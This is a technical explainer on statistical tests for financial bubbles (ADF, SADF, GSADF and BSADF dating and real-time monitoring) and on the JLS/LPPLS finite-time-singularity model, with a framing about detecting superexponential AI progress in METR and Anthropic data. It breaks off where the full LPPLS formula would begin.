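# Explosive-root and finite-time-singularity tests for financial bubbles, and their use on AI progress

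## Exponential, explosive and singular growth

A financial bubble is an episode in which an asset's price rises well above the value of the payments its owners can expect from it, and then usually falls sharply. Econometricians and physicists have both built statistical tools to detect bubbles while they are still growing. Econometricians adapted the unit-root tests they already used on economic data to find when a price series starts and stops growing explosively. Physicists drew on models of abrupt transitions, such as the rupture of materials. They fit prices with a curve that becomes infinite, or infinitely steep, at a particular date, and interpret that date as the likely end of the boom.

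Both approaches depend on whether a statistician can tell, while it is happening, that a series has begun to grow faster than exponentially. The same question now comes up about AI. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In its original data the frontier horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is steady exponential growth. Later in 2026 METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025, and METR estimated the speed-up at between 1.3 and 3 times. That might be a single change of pace or the beginning of runaway growth, and the two look alike at first.

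### Three curves that double in the first period

Three curves can start at 1, reach 2 after one period, and then grow at different rates. The exponential, 2^t, doubles every period. The double exponential, 2^(2^t − 1), equals 1, 2, 8 and 128 at t = 0, 1, 2 and 3. The hyperbola, 1/(1 − t/2), reaches 4 at t = 1.5 and 8 at t = 1.75, and grows without bound as t approaches 2, where its denominator is zero.

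| t | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 3.55 | 4 |
| 1.75 | 3.36 | 5.15 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 3 | 8 | 128 | no meaning |

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so a quantity with a constant percentage growth rate follows a straight line. The base-2 logarithms of the exponential are 0, 1, 2, 3, which lie on such a line. Those of the double exponential are 0, 1, 3, 7, which curve upward and themselves follow an exponential curve. The logarithm of the hyperbola also curves upward, and becomes vertical at t = 2. Growth is superexponential when the percentage growth rate itself rises, as it does for both the double exponential and the hyperbola.

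Only the hyperbola has a finite-time singularity. Its successive doublings take 1 period, then 1/2, then 1/4, and so on, so infinitely many of them fit into 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 periods. The double exponential also doubles faster and faster, in 1, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 periods, but its doubling times shrink too slowly to have a finite sum. The first k doublings take log2(k + 1) periods, which grows without limit as k increases, so the curve is finite at every date.

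Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the general condition for a finite-time singularity. If a quantity at level A grows at the rate f(A), each small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). A singularity exists if these times add up to a finite total from the starting level to infinity. Growth proportional to A² meets this condition and produces a hyperbola, while growth proportional to A log(A) narrowly fails it and produces a double exponential.

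Ord doubts that real feedback often reaches a singularity. Improvement comes in rounds, with one generation of chips or AI systems helping to build the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. However large those amounts are, the result is superexponential growth without a singularity. A singular curve may still describe a stretch of history well, even if the formula fails before its singularity date.

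It is rarely possible to tell from data which kind of superexponential growth is under way. In the table, the double exponential and the hyperbola stay within 0.3% of each other for the whole first period. The same problem arises with real prices. Earlier researchers had fitted double exponentials to seven hyperinflations, including Germany's in the early 1920s. *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, by Sornette, Takayasu and Zhou, fits singular curves to the same episodes and reports excellent agreement for four of them. According to the paper, the two forms are practically indistinguishable until the time left before the singularity is about as short as one time step of the process. A singular fit therefore gives an end date well before the data can confirm that there is one. The paper also distinguishes curves whose logarithm becomes infinite from curves whose logarithm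 stays finite while its slope becomes infinite. The LPPLS model, the physicists' usual bubble curve, is of the second kind.

World population shows how hard it can be to date a singularity even when the acceleration is clear. The population took 123 years to grow from one billion to two, and 47 to grow from two to four. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found the expected upward bend on a log scale. But curves with critical times of 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration, and a simple fit that left the critical time free put it at 2078. The population growth rate had already peaked in 1970.

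### Random walks, drift and roots

Most data arrive at intervals, so econometricians describe growth by a rule that links each value to the one before:

y(t) = d + ρ × y(t−1) + shock

The coefficient ρ, which multiplies the previous value, is the root. The shock is a random disturbance with an average of zero. When ρ = 1, the series has a unit root, which means that the effects of shocks neither fade nor grow. The constant d is then the drift, the average amount the series gains per period. If d is also 0, the series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a shock, like a gambler's running total on fair coin tosses. A root above 1 is explosive.

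Phillips, Wu and Yu (2007), in *Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, compare roots of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.02. Fifty periods after a shock of 10, its effect on the series is about 0.05 with a root of 0.9, 10 with a root of 1.0, and about 27 with a root of 1.02.

The meaning of an explosive root depends on whether y is the raw quantity or its logarithm. In the raw quantity, an explosive root is ordinary exponential growth. The exponential curve above follows x(t) = 2 × x(t−1), so its root is 2. A savings account at 2% interest has a root of 1.02, which is also explosive, but it is not a bubble.

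In logarithms, the exponential becomes y(t) = 1 + y(t−1), a unit root with a drift of 1. The double exponential becomes y(t) = 1 + 2 × y(t−1), which has the same drift but a root of 2, and turns 0 into 1, 1 into 3 and 3 into 7. An explosive root in the logarithm therefore means superexponential growth without a singularity. The hyperbola fits neither rule, because the root it would need keeps rising as t = 2 approaches. An explosive-root test may well give a positive result on a hyperbola, but the rule behind the test does not include a date for the singularity.

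The bend in Anthropic's scores could be a change in drift rather than an explosive root. For example, the log values 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 follow a line that becomes twice as steep and then stays straight, with a root of 1 throughout. With an explosive root, the gains themselves would keep growing. One or two steep gains fit either account, so telling them apart takes several more. The bend could also be a one-off jump that leaves the slope unchanged afterwards. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that the publicly released models alone would allow this reading, with the jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out.

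Outsiders can't check this very far. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, a companion post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), points to another difficulty, since noisier measurements hide small changes in slope.

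### Why economists expect bubbles to be explosive

The economic argument starts from what a buyer will pay. If investors require a return r, today's price must equal next period's expected price plus payout, divided by 1 + r. Skrobotov (2022), in *Testing for explosive bubbles*, starts his review of the field from this condition. Applying it over and over gives

P(t) = expected D(t+1)/(1+r) + expected D(t+2)/(1+r)² + … + B(t)

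where P is the price and D the payout, such as a dividend. The discounted payouts add up to the fundamental value. B is the bubble term, the part of the price that buyers pay only because they expect to sell to someone else for more. The condition on the price then forces a condition on the bubble:

expected B(t+1) = (1 + r) × B(t)

Suppose an asset pays 5 a year for ever and investors require a 5% annual return. Its fundamental value is 100. If it trades at 110, the bubble is 10. A buyer at 110 needs a return of 5.50 and receives a payout of 5, so the buyer must expect the price to rise by 0.50, which means the bubble must grow to 10.50. The bubble must keep growing by 5% a year, and after fifty years it is about 115, larger than the fundamental value. Economists call this a rational bubble because no one in the example is irrational.

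A bubble that might burst has to grow faster while it lasts to give buyers the same expected return. If that return is 5% a year and the bubble has a 15% chance of vanishing in any year, a surviving bubble must grow from 10 to about 12.35 in a year, a gain of 23.5%. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, simulate bubbles of roughly this type, with a 5% return and an 85% chance of survival once the bubble is large.

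The bubble in the example has an explosive root in raw levels, so it grows exponentially and no faster. The growth rate of the whole price rises from about 0.45% in the first year to about 2.7% a year after fifty years, and approaches 5% without passing it. The logarithm of the price therefore curves upward for a long time and then straightens out. The price grows superexponentially only for a time, even if the bubble never bursts.

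Explosive prices point to a bubble only if fundamentals are not also explosive. In the Nasdaq study, Phillips and colleagues therefore ran the same test on dividends as on prices. But they also show that a changing discount rate can make fundamental values briefly explosive, so testing dividends can't rule out fundamentals as the cause. They use the term "exuberance" and leave open whether investors had good reasons for it.

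Physicists in this field object to starting from exponential growth. A survey by the economist Gürkaynak (2008), cited in *Super-exponential bubbles in lab experiments* (2012), concluded that econometric tests could not detect bubbles with satisfactory certainty, because for each paper that found a bubble, another fitted the data equally well without one. *Clarifications to Questions and Criticisms on the Johansen-Ledoit-Sornette Bubble Model* (2011) attributes part of this difficulty to fundamentals and bubbles both growing exponentially. It instead defines a bubble as growth faster than exponential, on the grounds that an economy growing at a steady rate cannot sustain it.

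Laboratory markets offer some support, because the experimenters know the fundamental value. In the 2012 experiments, a constant growth rate could not account for the price run-ups, and models with positive feedback did better. This is decent evidence that bubbles can be superexponential, but not that all superexponential growth is a bubble. A falling discount rate is as much a problem for the physicists' definition as for the economists'.

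### Null hypothesis, false alarms, power and delay

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester keeps unless there is strong evidence against it. For explosive-root tests, the null is a unit root, meaning no bubble. In the version that Phillips, Shi and Yu use, the log or ratio under study is a random walk with at most a small drift, so small that random movements outweigh it in a long sample. This assumption suits share prices relative to dividends better than it suits a series that climbs steadily. Skrobotov also reports a finding by Sollis (2016) that a break in the drift can make an early explosive-root test wrongly reject the null.

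The tester computes a statistic and rejects the null if it exceeds a critical value. A regulator might run such a test on 200 housing markets, 20 of which have a bubble. The false-alarm rate is the share of bubble-free markets in which the test rejects the null, so a rate of 5% gives 9 false alarms among the other 180 markets. Power is the share of bubbles that the test detects, so 80% power gives 16 true alarms, for a total of 25. If only 2 of the 200 markets had bubbles, the same test would give about 10 false alarms and fewer than 2 true ones. When bubbles are rare, most alarms may be false even though the false-alarm rate is only 5%.

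Detection delay is the time between the start of an explosive episode and the alarm. If a bubble begins in January, the statistic crosses its critical value in October and the market peaks in December, the delay is nine months and the regulator has two months left before the peak. Some delay is unavoidable, because the first few explosive values look like a chance run of gains in a random walk. Repeated checking also makes false alarms more likely. Running a 5% test every month would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of bubble-free years if the months were independent. Because they are not, the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The SADF family of tests corrects for this by comparing the largest of many statistics with a higher critical value.

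Phillips and colleagues want a warning system that gives few false alarms, to spare regulators needless interventions, and detects a high share of real bubbles early enough for regulators to act. For a given test and amount of data, these goals conflict, because a higher critical value reduces false alarms but misses more bubbles and detects others later.

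## How the explosive-root tests work

All the tests in this family run one regression many times, on different stretches of a series. The regression comes from the rule y(t) = d + ρ × y(t−1) + shock. Subtracting y(t−1) from both sides leaves the change in the series on the left:

y(t) − y(t−1) = α + β × y(t−1) + ψ × (previous change) + … + shock

The constant α is the part of each change that does not depend on the level of the series, so it corresponds to the drift d. The slope β equals ρ − 1, so it is 0 for a unit root, positive for an explosive root, and negative for a series that tends to return to an average. The ψ terms allow for short-lived momentum. A rise this month often makes a rise next month slightly more likely, and ignoring this would distort the estimate of β. The augmented Dickey-Fuller (ADF) test is so named because it adds these terms to Dickey and Fuller's original test.

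β measures how much the gain at each step depends on the current level, as two short series without noise show. The series 0, 1, 2, 3 gains 1 at every step regardless of its level, so α is 1 and β is 0. The series 0, 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.641 gains 1, 1.1, 1.21 and 1.331. Each extra unit of level adds 0.1 to the gain, so α is still 1 but β is 0.1, and the root is 1.1.

Shocks in real series can produce a positive slope by chance. The series 0, 0.9, 1.7, 3.0, 4.1 is a steady gain of 1 per period plus disturbances of −0.1, −0.2, +0.3 and +0.1. The best-fitting line through its gains has a slope of 0.10, the same as in the explosive series. But the gains scatter around that line, and the slope's standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is also about 0.10. The ADF statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, so here it is about 1.0, which is weak evidence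 from four gains. In the noiseless explosive series, the gains lie exactly on the line, so the standard error is 0 and the ratio has no upper limit.

The standard error is smaller when the shocks are smaller, when there are more observations, and when the levels cover a wider range. A long run-up in prices widens the range of levels and adds observations, so a strong bubble can give a very large ratio even though its slope is only a few hundredths.

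Economists normally use the ADF statistic to look for roots below 1, and reject the unit root when the statistic is strongly negative. Bubble tests are called right-tailed because they reject the unit root when the statistic is unusually high. Ordinary t-tables don't work for either test. In a random walk, the estimated slope tends to be slightly below its true value of 0, so the statistic does not follow the usual distribution.

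### Why tests on whole samples missed bubbles

The obvious procedure, running one regression on all the data, fails. Skrobotov explains why through a dispute between Diba and Grossman (1988) and Evans (1991). Diba and Grossman reasoned that a rational bubble would make price changes explosive as well as prices. They therefore proposed ruling out a bubble if price changes fluctuate around a fixed average and prices and dividends stay tied together in the long run.

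They also argued for looking at the whole sample, because a rational bubble that has burst completely can never start again. A rational bubble cannot be negative, because a negative bubble would also grow in size and eventually take the expected price below zero. It must also grow at the rate r on average, so if it is 0 today, its expected value tomorrow is 0. Since it can't be negative, it can average 0 only if it is 0.

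Evans avoided this with a rational bubble that never bursts completely. In the yearly version that Phillips and colleagues simulate in their 2013 paper on multiple bubbles, the bubble starts at 0.5 and may collapse in any year after it passes 1. A collapse takes it back to about 0.5 and it then grows again, which produces a series of booms and crashes.

Crashes can make the full-sample test miss a bubble. Suppose the explosive series above collapses after its fifth value, giving 0, 1, 2.1, 3.31, 4.641, 0. The first four changes still fit a slope of 0.1 perfectly. But the last change, −4.641, starts from the highest level in the series and pulls the slope of the whole regression down to about −1, the slope of a stable series that returns straight to its average. Evans showed that the Diba-Grossman tests had little power against bubbles that collapse like this, because the boom occupies a small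 part of the sample and the collapse resembles ordinary reversion to a mean.

### SADF: moving the end of the sample

In the Nasdaq study, published in 2011, Phillips and colleagues ran the same regression on more than one stretch of data. For a series of 400 months, a tester might calculate the ADF statistic for the first 40 months, then recalculate it after adding each later month, up to month 400. This gives 361 statistics. The SADF statistic is their supremum, or largest value.

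If a bubble peaks in month 333, one of those windows ends in month 333, before the crash enters the data. In the six-value example, the window that ends at the fifth value gives a slope of 0.1. The later window gives −1, but this doesn't lower the result, because SADF takes only the highest ratio.

But every SADF window still starts with the first observation, so a window that ends at the peak of a late bubble also contains all the earlier crashes, which can keep the test from detecting the bubble. Phillips and colleagues show this with a simulated series of 400 months, built on the Evans pattern with several booms and collapses of different sizes. The largest SADF ratio is 0.71, from the window covering months 1 to 333. This is below even the 10% critical value of 1.19, so a tester would conclude that the series contains no bubble. When they discard the first 200 months and run the test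 again, the ratio is 1.39, above the 5% critical value of 1.30, so the test now detects a bubble. For a window covering only the main boom, months 289 to 333, the ratio is 8.59.

### GSADF and BSADF: moving both ends

Choosing the window by eye would make the test worthless, since anyone can find a steep stretch in a random walk by searching for one. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2015), in *Testing for multiple bubbles*, the published version of the 2013 paper, make the search systematic and raise the critical value to pay for it. The procedure has five steps:

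1. Set a minimum window length, for example 40 months.
2. Choose an end date. Run the ADF regression on every window that ends there and is at least as long as the minimum, so that the start ranges from the first observation to 39 months before the end date.
3. Keep the largest ratio. This is the BSADF statistic for that date. The B stands for "backward", because the windows stretch back from a fixed end.
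4. Repeat for every possible end date, which gives a BSADF value for each month from month 40 onwards.
5. Take the largest BSADF value. This is the GSADF statistic for the whole series.

With 400 months and a 40-month minimum, the BSADF statistic for the last month uses 361 windows, and the GSADF statistic uses 65,341. These 65,341 include the window from month 289 to month 333, so the GSADF statistic for the simulated series is 8.59, far above the 1% critical value of 2.71. GSADF can never be smaller than SADF on the same data with the same minimum window, because it uses all of the SADF windows.

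GSADF tests whether the series contains an explosive episode anywhere. BSADF tests whether it appears explosive at a given date, using only the data up to that date, so an analyst can calculate it as the data come in.

### The minimum window

A short minimum window lets the test find brief or early episodes, but a regression on a handful of points gives erratic ratios. A long one gives steadier ratios and a later start, since no date inside the first window can have a statistic. Skrobotov gives the rule that Phillips, Shi and Yu recommend, in which the minimum window, as a share of the T observations, is

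0.01 + 1.8/√T

As the sample grows, the share falls but the number of observations rises. With 100 observations the share is 0.19, or 19 observations, and with 400 it is 0.10, or 40 observations. RDocumentation's *PSY*, the manual page for a function in the R package psymonitor, gives the same formula as the default, so analysts use it unless they choose another value.

The rule is a compromise that does not follow from the theory. For monthly S&P 500 data from 1871 to 2010 (1,680 observations), it gives a minimum window of about 90 months, while the 2013 working paper used 36 months on the same data. A series of only 20 observations would have a minimum window of 8, so the first 7 dates could not be tested. Eight points are very few for estimating a constant, a slope and a standard error, even before adding any ψ terms.

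The bubbles also limit the window's length. It must be no longer than the data before the first bubble, or the analyst cannot date that bubble's start. It must also be shorter than the gap between two bubbles, or no window can separate them.

### Where the critical values come from

Phillips and colleagues obtain critical values by simulation. For a sample of 400 observations, a researcher generates thousands of 400-step random walks without bubbles and calculates the GSADF statistic for each. The 95% critical value is the value that only 5% of these statistics exceed. The 2013 paper uses 5,000 random walks for each sample size. It also gives asymptotic critical values, which are for a sample of unlimited length, and approximates them with 2,000 random walks of 2,000 steps.

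The critical value rises with the number of windows a test searches. The table lists the paper's asymptotic 95% critical values and the number of windows each test would use on 400 observations.

| Minimum window, as share of sample | SADF windows | SADF critical value | GSADF windows | GSADF critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 241 | 1.18 | 29,161 | 1.56 |
| 0.2 | 321 | 1.38 | 51,681 | 1.92 |
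| 0.1 | 361 | 1.49 | 65,341 | 2.14 |

A GSADF statistic of 1.8 would therefore be significant with a minimum window of 0.4 but not with one of 0.2. Shortening the minimum window can also raise the statistic, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows why the tester should choose the minimum window before looking at the result. The thresholds rise much more slowly than the number of windows because most windows overlap. Two windows that share 200 of their 201 months give almost the same ratio, so the second adds very little chance of a fluke. Shorter windows add more because their ratios are more erratic.

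Sample size has little effect on the critical values once the minimum window is a fixed share of the sample. With a share of 0.4, the 95% GSADF critical value is 1.48 for 100 observations, 1.52 for 200 and 1.55 for 400, and the asymptotic value is 1.56. With a share of 0.1 and 400 observations, it is 2.21, slightly above the asymptotic value of 2.14.

### Dating an episode

If GSADF exceeds its critical value, the next step is to date the explosive episode. The date-stamping rule compares the BSADF statistic for each date with a critical value for that date. The episode starts on the first date when the statistic rises above the critical value and ends on the first later date when it falls below. Suppose the critical value is about 1.0 and the monthly BSADF values from January to August are 0.4, 0.8, 1.3, 1.9, 2.4, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.5. Under this rule, the episode starts in March and ends in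 August.

The statistic can also cross the line for a month or two by chance, so Phillips and colleagues require an episode to last longer than δ × log(T), where the analyst sets δ according to the frequency of the data. Their example is a 30-year sample with a minimum duration of about one year, which they admit is arbitrary, and for monthly data they give δ = 5. This works with base-10 logarithms, where the logarithm of 360 months is about 2.56 and the minimum is 12.8 months. With natural logarithms the minimum would be 29 months, so anyone copying δ = 5 needs to check the base.

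The formula starts looking for an episode's end date only after the minimum duration has passed. Taken literally, it would stretch a one-month blip into an episode of minimum length, even though the condition's stated purpose is to exclude blips. To exclude them, an analyst has to go back and discard episodes in which the statistic soon fell below the line.

A price that falls faster and faster can also cause a crossing. The series 0, −1, −2.1, −3.31 is the earlier explosive series with the signs reversed, and the regression gives it the same slope of 0.1. Skrobotov notes that the GSADF procedure can detect crises as well as bubbles. The statistic alone doesn't distinguish the two, so the analyst has to look at which way the series was moving.

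### What consistent dating promises

Phillips and colleagues prove that the BSADF dates are consistent, in a fairly limited sense. The proof assumes that the sample grows without limit while the bubble keeps its relative place in it, so a bubble that runs from observation 40 to 55 in a sample of 100 would run from 400 to 550 in a sample of 1,000. The estimated start, as a share of the sample, then converges on the true share of 0.40, meaning that the chance of missing it by more than any given amount falls towards zero. The same holds for the end.

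Consistency here means that the dating error shrinks toward zero as a share of the sample, but the error in months can persist. Being 10 observations late is an error of 10% in a sample of 100 and 1% in a sample of 1,000, so a procedure that was always ten months late would still be consistent. A regulator who wants to act before the peak cares about the delay in months.

The imagined bubble also becomes easier to see as the sample grows. The theory uses a "mildly explosive" root of 1 + c/T^α, with α between 0 and 1, which gets closer to 1 in longer samples. With c = 1 and α = 0.6, the values in the 2013 paper's simulations, the root is 1.063 for 100 observations and about 1.016 for 1,000. But a bubble that fills 15% of the sample lasts 15 periods in the shorter sample and 150 in the longer one, so the total growth rises from a factor of about 2.5 to more than 10. An analyst studying one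 actual bubble doesn't get this benefit, because adding decades of earlier data doesn't make the bubble any larger.

In theory, the probability of dating a false bubble in a bubble-free series falls to zero as the sample grows. This requires the critical value to rise without limit, but slowly enough that the statistic still exceeds it during a real bubble. A rate such as log(T) would meet both conditions. In applications, however, researchers usually keep the significance level at 5%, as Phillips and colleagues acknowledge. The statistic at each date in a bubble-free series then has about a 5% chance of exceeding its critical value, however long the sample is. The proof that false alarms disappear no longer applies, and the preliminary GSADF test becomes the main protection against them.

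### Why SADF can miss or misdate a later bubble

The Nasdaq study also dated its bubble by the first crossing, but for each date it used only the ADF statistic from the window starting at the first observation. Those date estimates are consistent too if the sample contains one bubble. The 2013 paper derives how they behave when the sample contains two bubbles with the same root.

When the later bubble begins, the window already contains all of the earlier boom and its collapse. These are the largest movements in the data, so they dominate the regression, and the estimated root is below 1 even while the later bubble is inflating. It stays below 1 until the later run-up is large enough to outweigh the earlier one. Both bubbles grow at the same rate, so this takes about as long as the earlier bubble lasted.

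In the large-sample theory, the old procedure misses a later bubble that is shorter than the earlier one, and if the later bubble is longer, it dates the start late by the length of the earlier bubble. Suppose a sample of 400 months has one bubble from month 80 to month 120 and another from month 240 to month 300. The earlier bubble lasted 40 months, so the procedure dates the start of the later one at month 280, when 20 of its 60 months are left. If the later bubble had burst at month 270, the procedure would have missed it.

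BSADF avoids this because some of its windows begin after the earlier crash. A simpler remedy is to restart the old procedure whenever a bubble ends, and Phillips and colleagues show that this also gives consistent dates for both bubbles. But each restart needs enough new observations to fill a minimum window, so the procedure can miss a bubble that soon follows the last one. It also depends on having dated the previous collapse correctly.

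### The assumptions behind the guarantees

The simulated critical values describe random walks of a particular kind, and a series that differs from them may have a different false-alarm rate.

The drift has to be negligible. Phillips and colleagues write the drift per period as d/T^η, where T is the sample length, so it shrinks in longer samples at a rate set by η. The critical values hold when η is above 0.5. An example with d = 1 and 400 observations, with shocks of typical size 1, shows why. The random part of the series moves by about √400, or 20, over the whole sample. The drift adds up to 1 if η = 1, which is small by comparison, and to 20 if η = 0.5, which is as large as the random part. If η = 0, the drift adds up to 400, and the series is close to a straight line, like the logarithm of a steadily growing quantity.

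According to Skrobotov, Phillips and his co-authors advised in 2014 always including the constant α in the regression and comparing the statistic with critical values for both weak and strong drift. They also thought it made little sense to include a constant or a trend in the model of the explosive episode itself. If a series had a root of 1.05 plus a steady trend, the trend would compound, and the path would be implausibly steep for most real data.

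The tests require the variance of the shocks to be stable in the long run. Temporary bursts of volatility, which are common in share prices, do not distort the SADF family of tests in large samples, but lasting changes do. Harvey and colleagues showed in 2016 that if the variance jumps to a new level, or trends up or down, the SADF test rejects the null too often, because a bubble-free series no longer behaves like a random walk with shocks of constant variance.

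Their solution is a "wild bootstrap", which builds artificial series from the data. The researcher multiplies each observed change by a new random number drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, then adds up the results to make an artificial series. The multiplication scrambles the direction of the changes, which removes any explosive pattern. But large changes stay large on average, and in the same places, so the artificial series becomes volatile when the real one did. The researcher repeats this many times and calculates the test statistic each time to get critical values that suit the volatility of the actual data. Harvey and colleagues did this for SADF, and the same steps work for GSADF. Other researchers use only the sign of each change, not its size. This makes the test immune to shifts in volatility but less likely to detect strong bubbles.

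The sample and each window must also contain enough observations, and each ψ term uses up data. In long samples, researchers often use a statistical criterion to choose how many ψ terms to include. The GSADF test would apply that criterion to thousands of short windows, which raised the false-alarm rate in simulations. Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend using the same small number of ψ terms in every window.

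Long-memory shocks, whose influence on later shocks fades very slowly, also distort the standard SADF test. Lui showed in 2019 that they make the test statistic grow without limit as the sample lengthens, even when there is no bubble. He replaced the usual estimate of the shocks' variance with one that allows for long memory.

### Monitoring in real time

A critical value designed for a single test does not control the chance of a false alarm when a researcher reruns the test every month for a year or two. Phillips and Shi (2018), in *Real Time Monitoring of Asset Markets*, combine the BSADF procedure with a bootstrap that allows for changing volatility. In the version that Skrobotov describes, the researcher generates bubble-free series, records the largest BSADF value in each over a chosen span, and takes the critical value from those maxima. With a 24-month span, the 5% false-alarm rate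 applies to the whole two years.

Astill and colleagues use a simpler alarm. They calculate a statistic on short stretches of data from a training period that the analyst believes was free of bubbles, and record the highest value. Any later value above that record triggers an alarm. The statistic measures whether the last few changes have been getting larger, and they recommend using about ten changes. The method suits short bubbles that are still going at the end of the sample, where the GSADF test does worse. Its weakness is that a bubble in the training period may set the record so high that no later value exceeds it.

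Other monitors use CUSUM statistics, which add up the changes since monitoring began and scale the total by the typical size of a change. Kurozumi found that these detect a bubble sooner than ADF-type monitors when it starts soon after monitoring begins, and later proposed using both together.

All of these test for the start of a bubble. In *Real-Time Monitoring of Bubbles and Crashes*, Whitehouse, Harvey and Leybourne present a monitor for detecting a crash once an analyst has identified a bubble. They model the crash as a switch from an explosive root to a root below 1.

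## How the finite-time-singularity model works

The finite-time-singularity model estimates in advance when a boom will end, whereas the monitors above detect a change only after it has begun. *Crashes as Critical Points* (Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, 2000) derives the model from a theory of how traders behave, which researchers call the JLS model after the three authors. The LPPLS model is the price curve that follows from this theory. In the theory, imitation among traders affects the chance of a crash, which in turn affects the price that investors will pay.

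### Imitation and the crash hazard

The theory has two kinds of trader. Rational traders know the odds of a crash, while noise traders copy the people around them. Each noise trader is either a buyer (+1) or a seller (−1) at any moment, according to the rule

state = sign of (K × sum of neighbours' states + σ × random shock)

K is the strength of imitation and σ is the weight of the trader's own whims. Suppose σ is 1 and a trader has four neighbours, three buying (+1 each) and one selling (−1), so their states add up to 2. If K is 0.1, the neighbours contribute only 0.2, and the trader sells anyway about 42% of the time. If K is 1, they contribute 2, and the trader sells about 2% of the time.

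When imitation is weak, individual whims cancel out and there are roughly as many buyers as sellers. As the strength of imitation, K, approaches a critical value Kc, groups of traders who agree with each other grow larger, and a small nudge can push most traders to the same side. Physicists use the same rule to describe how atoms line up in a magnet. Their work shows that the sensitivity to a nudge, called the susceptibility, grows as the power law (Kc − K)^(−γ) and becomes infinite at Kc.

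Johansen and colleagues then assume that K changes slowly and smoothly and first reaches Kc at the critical time tc. They also assume that the crash hazard behaves like the susceptibility. The hazard h is the probability per unit of time that the crash happens now, given that it has not happened yet:

h(t) = H × (tc − t)^(m − 1)

Here H is a positive constant and m lies between 0 and 1, so the hazard rises without limit as t approaches tc.

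The model relies heavily on these assumptions. Brée and Joseph (2013), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, note that nothing in the theory justifies the smooth rise in K or the link between K and the hazard. That link is also inexact. If each trader has four neighbours on a square grid, γ is 7/4, and a hazard that grew that fast would make the price infinite at tc. Johansen and colleagues argue that many measures of coordination follow some power law near a critical point, but they do not claim that the hazard matches the susceptibility exactly.

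A shorter derivation needs no network. It assumes that the hazard h increases at a rate proportional to h^δ. With δ = 3, a hazard that has doubled grows eight times as fast. Integrating the equation gives a hazard proportional to (tc − t)^(−1/2), which means m = 1/2. Any δ above 1 produces a singularity, but m lies between 0 and 1 only if δ is above 2. Since δ − 1 represents the number of other traders who influence a typical trader, that number must be more than one.

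### Why the price must accelerate

In the simplest version of the theory, the asset pays no dividends, the interest rate is zero and the rational traders don't mind risk. They bid the price up or down until the price they expect tomorrow equals today's price. If a crash would cut the price by a fraction κ, the price has to grow at the rate κ × h(t), where h(t) is the hazard of a crash, until a crash comes. With a 30% crash, the price must rise by about 0.6% a month if the hazard is 2% a month, and by about 3% a month if the hazard is 10%.

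Ilinski objected in 1999 that a constant expected price can't describe a bubble, because people buy into bubbles expecting the price to rise. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit replied in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* (1999) that he had confused two averages. The average return over all outcomes, including a crash, is zero, but the average over outcomes without a crash is positive and increases with the hazard. The bursting bubble described in the first section grew at a constant rate while it survived, because its chance of bursting was constant. In the JLS model the hazard keeps rising, so the growth rate rises too and the price grows superexponentially.

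Adding up the growth rates over time gives the log price:

ln p(t) = A + B × (tc − t)^m

A is the log price at tc and B equals −κH/m, which is negative. The table shows a price that would reach 100 at tc, with m = 0.5, B = −0.07, κ = 30% and time in months.

| Months before tc | Price | Growth per month | Crash hazard per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.35% | 1.2% |
| 25 | 70 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
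| 4 | 87 | 1.75% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 93 | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| 0 | 100 | infinite | infinite |

### Oscillations that speed up

The curve so far rises smoothly. Johansen and colleagues replace the grid with a hierarchical network to get oscillations. They start with two linked traders and replace the link with a diamond of four links, which adds two more traders. Then they do the same to each of the four links, and so on. After three rounds the network has 44 traders and 64 links. Most traders have two neighbours, and the original pair have eight each. This is meant to resemble a market with both individuals and giant pension funds.

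On such a network the exponent of the power law can be a complex number. A quantity x raised to an imaginary power iω equals cos(ω ln x) + i sin(ω ln x), so the imaginary part of the exponent makes the hazard oscillate. The oscillations are regular in the logarithm of the time left, so physicists call them log-periodic. In ordinary time they speed up as tc approaches. The time left until tc shrinks by a constant factor, e^(2π/ω), from one peak to the next. With ω = 9.06 the factor is 2, and the peaks might come 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 months before tc.

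This makes the oscillations useful for forecasting. If peaks occur at months 0, 16 and 24, the gaps are 16 and 8 months, so the remaining gaps should be 4, 2, 1 and so on. These add up to 8 months, which puts tc at month 32. But a small error in the date of a peak can change the estimate a lot. If noise moves the third peak from month 24 to month 26, the same calculation puts tc at about month 43.

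The oscillations are weak evidence for a hierarchical network of traders. *Market Crashes as Critical Phenomena?* (2017) finds the theorists' reasoning circular. They leave the network's shape open until they see oscillations in the data, then conclude that it must be roughly hierarchical. At other times they start from a plausible hierarchy and derive the oscillations. Johansen and colleagues also mention that the complex exponents behind the oscillations can arise without any hierarchy, so finding oscillations would not establish which mechanism produced them.

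### The formula and its parameters

Putting the oscillations into the hazard and adding up the growth rates again gives the full LPPLS formula:

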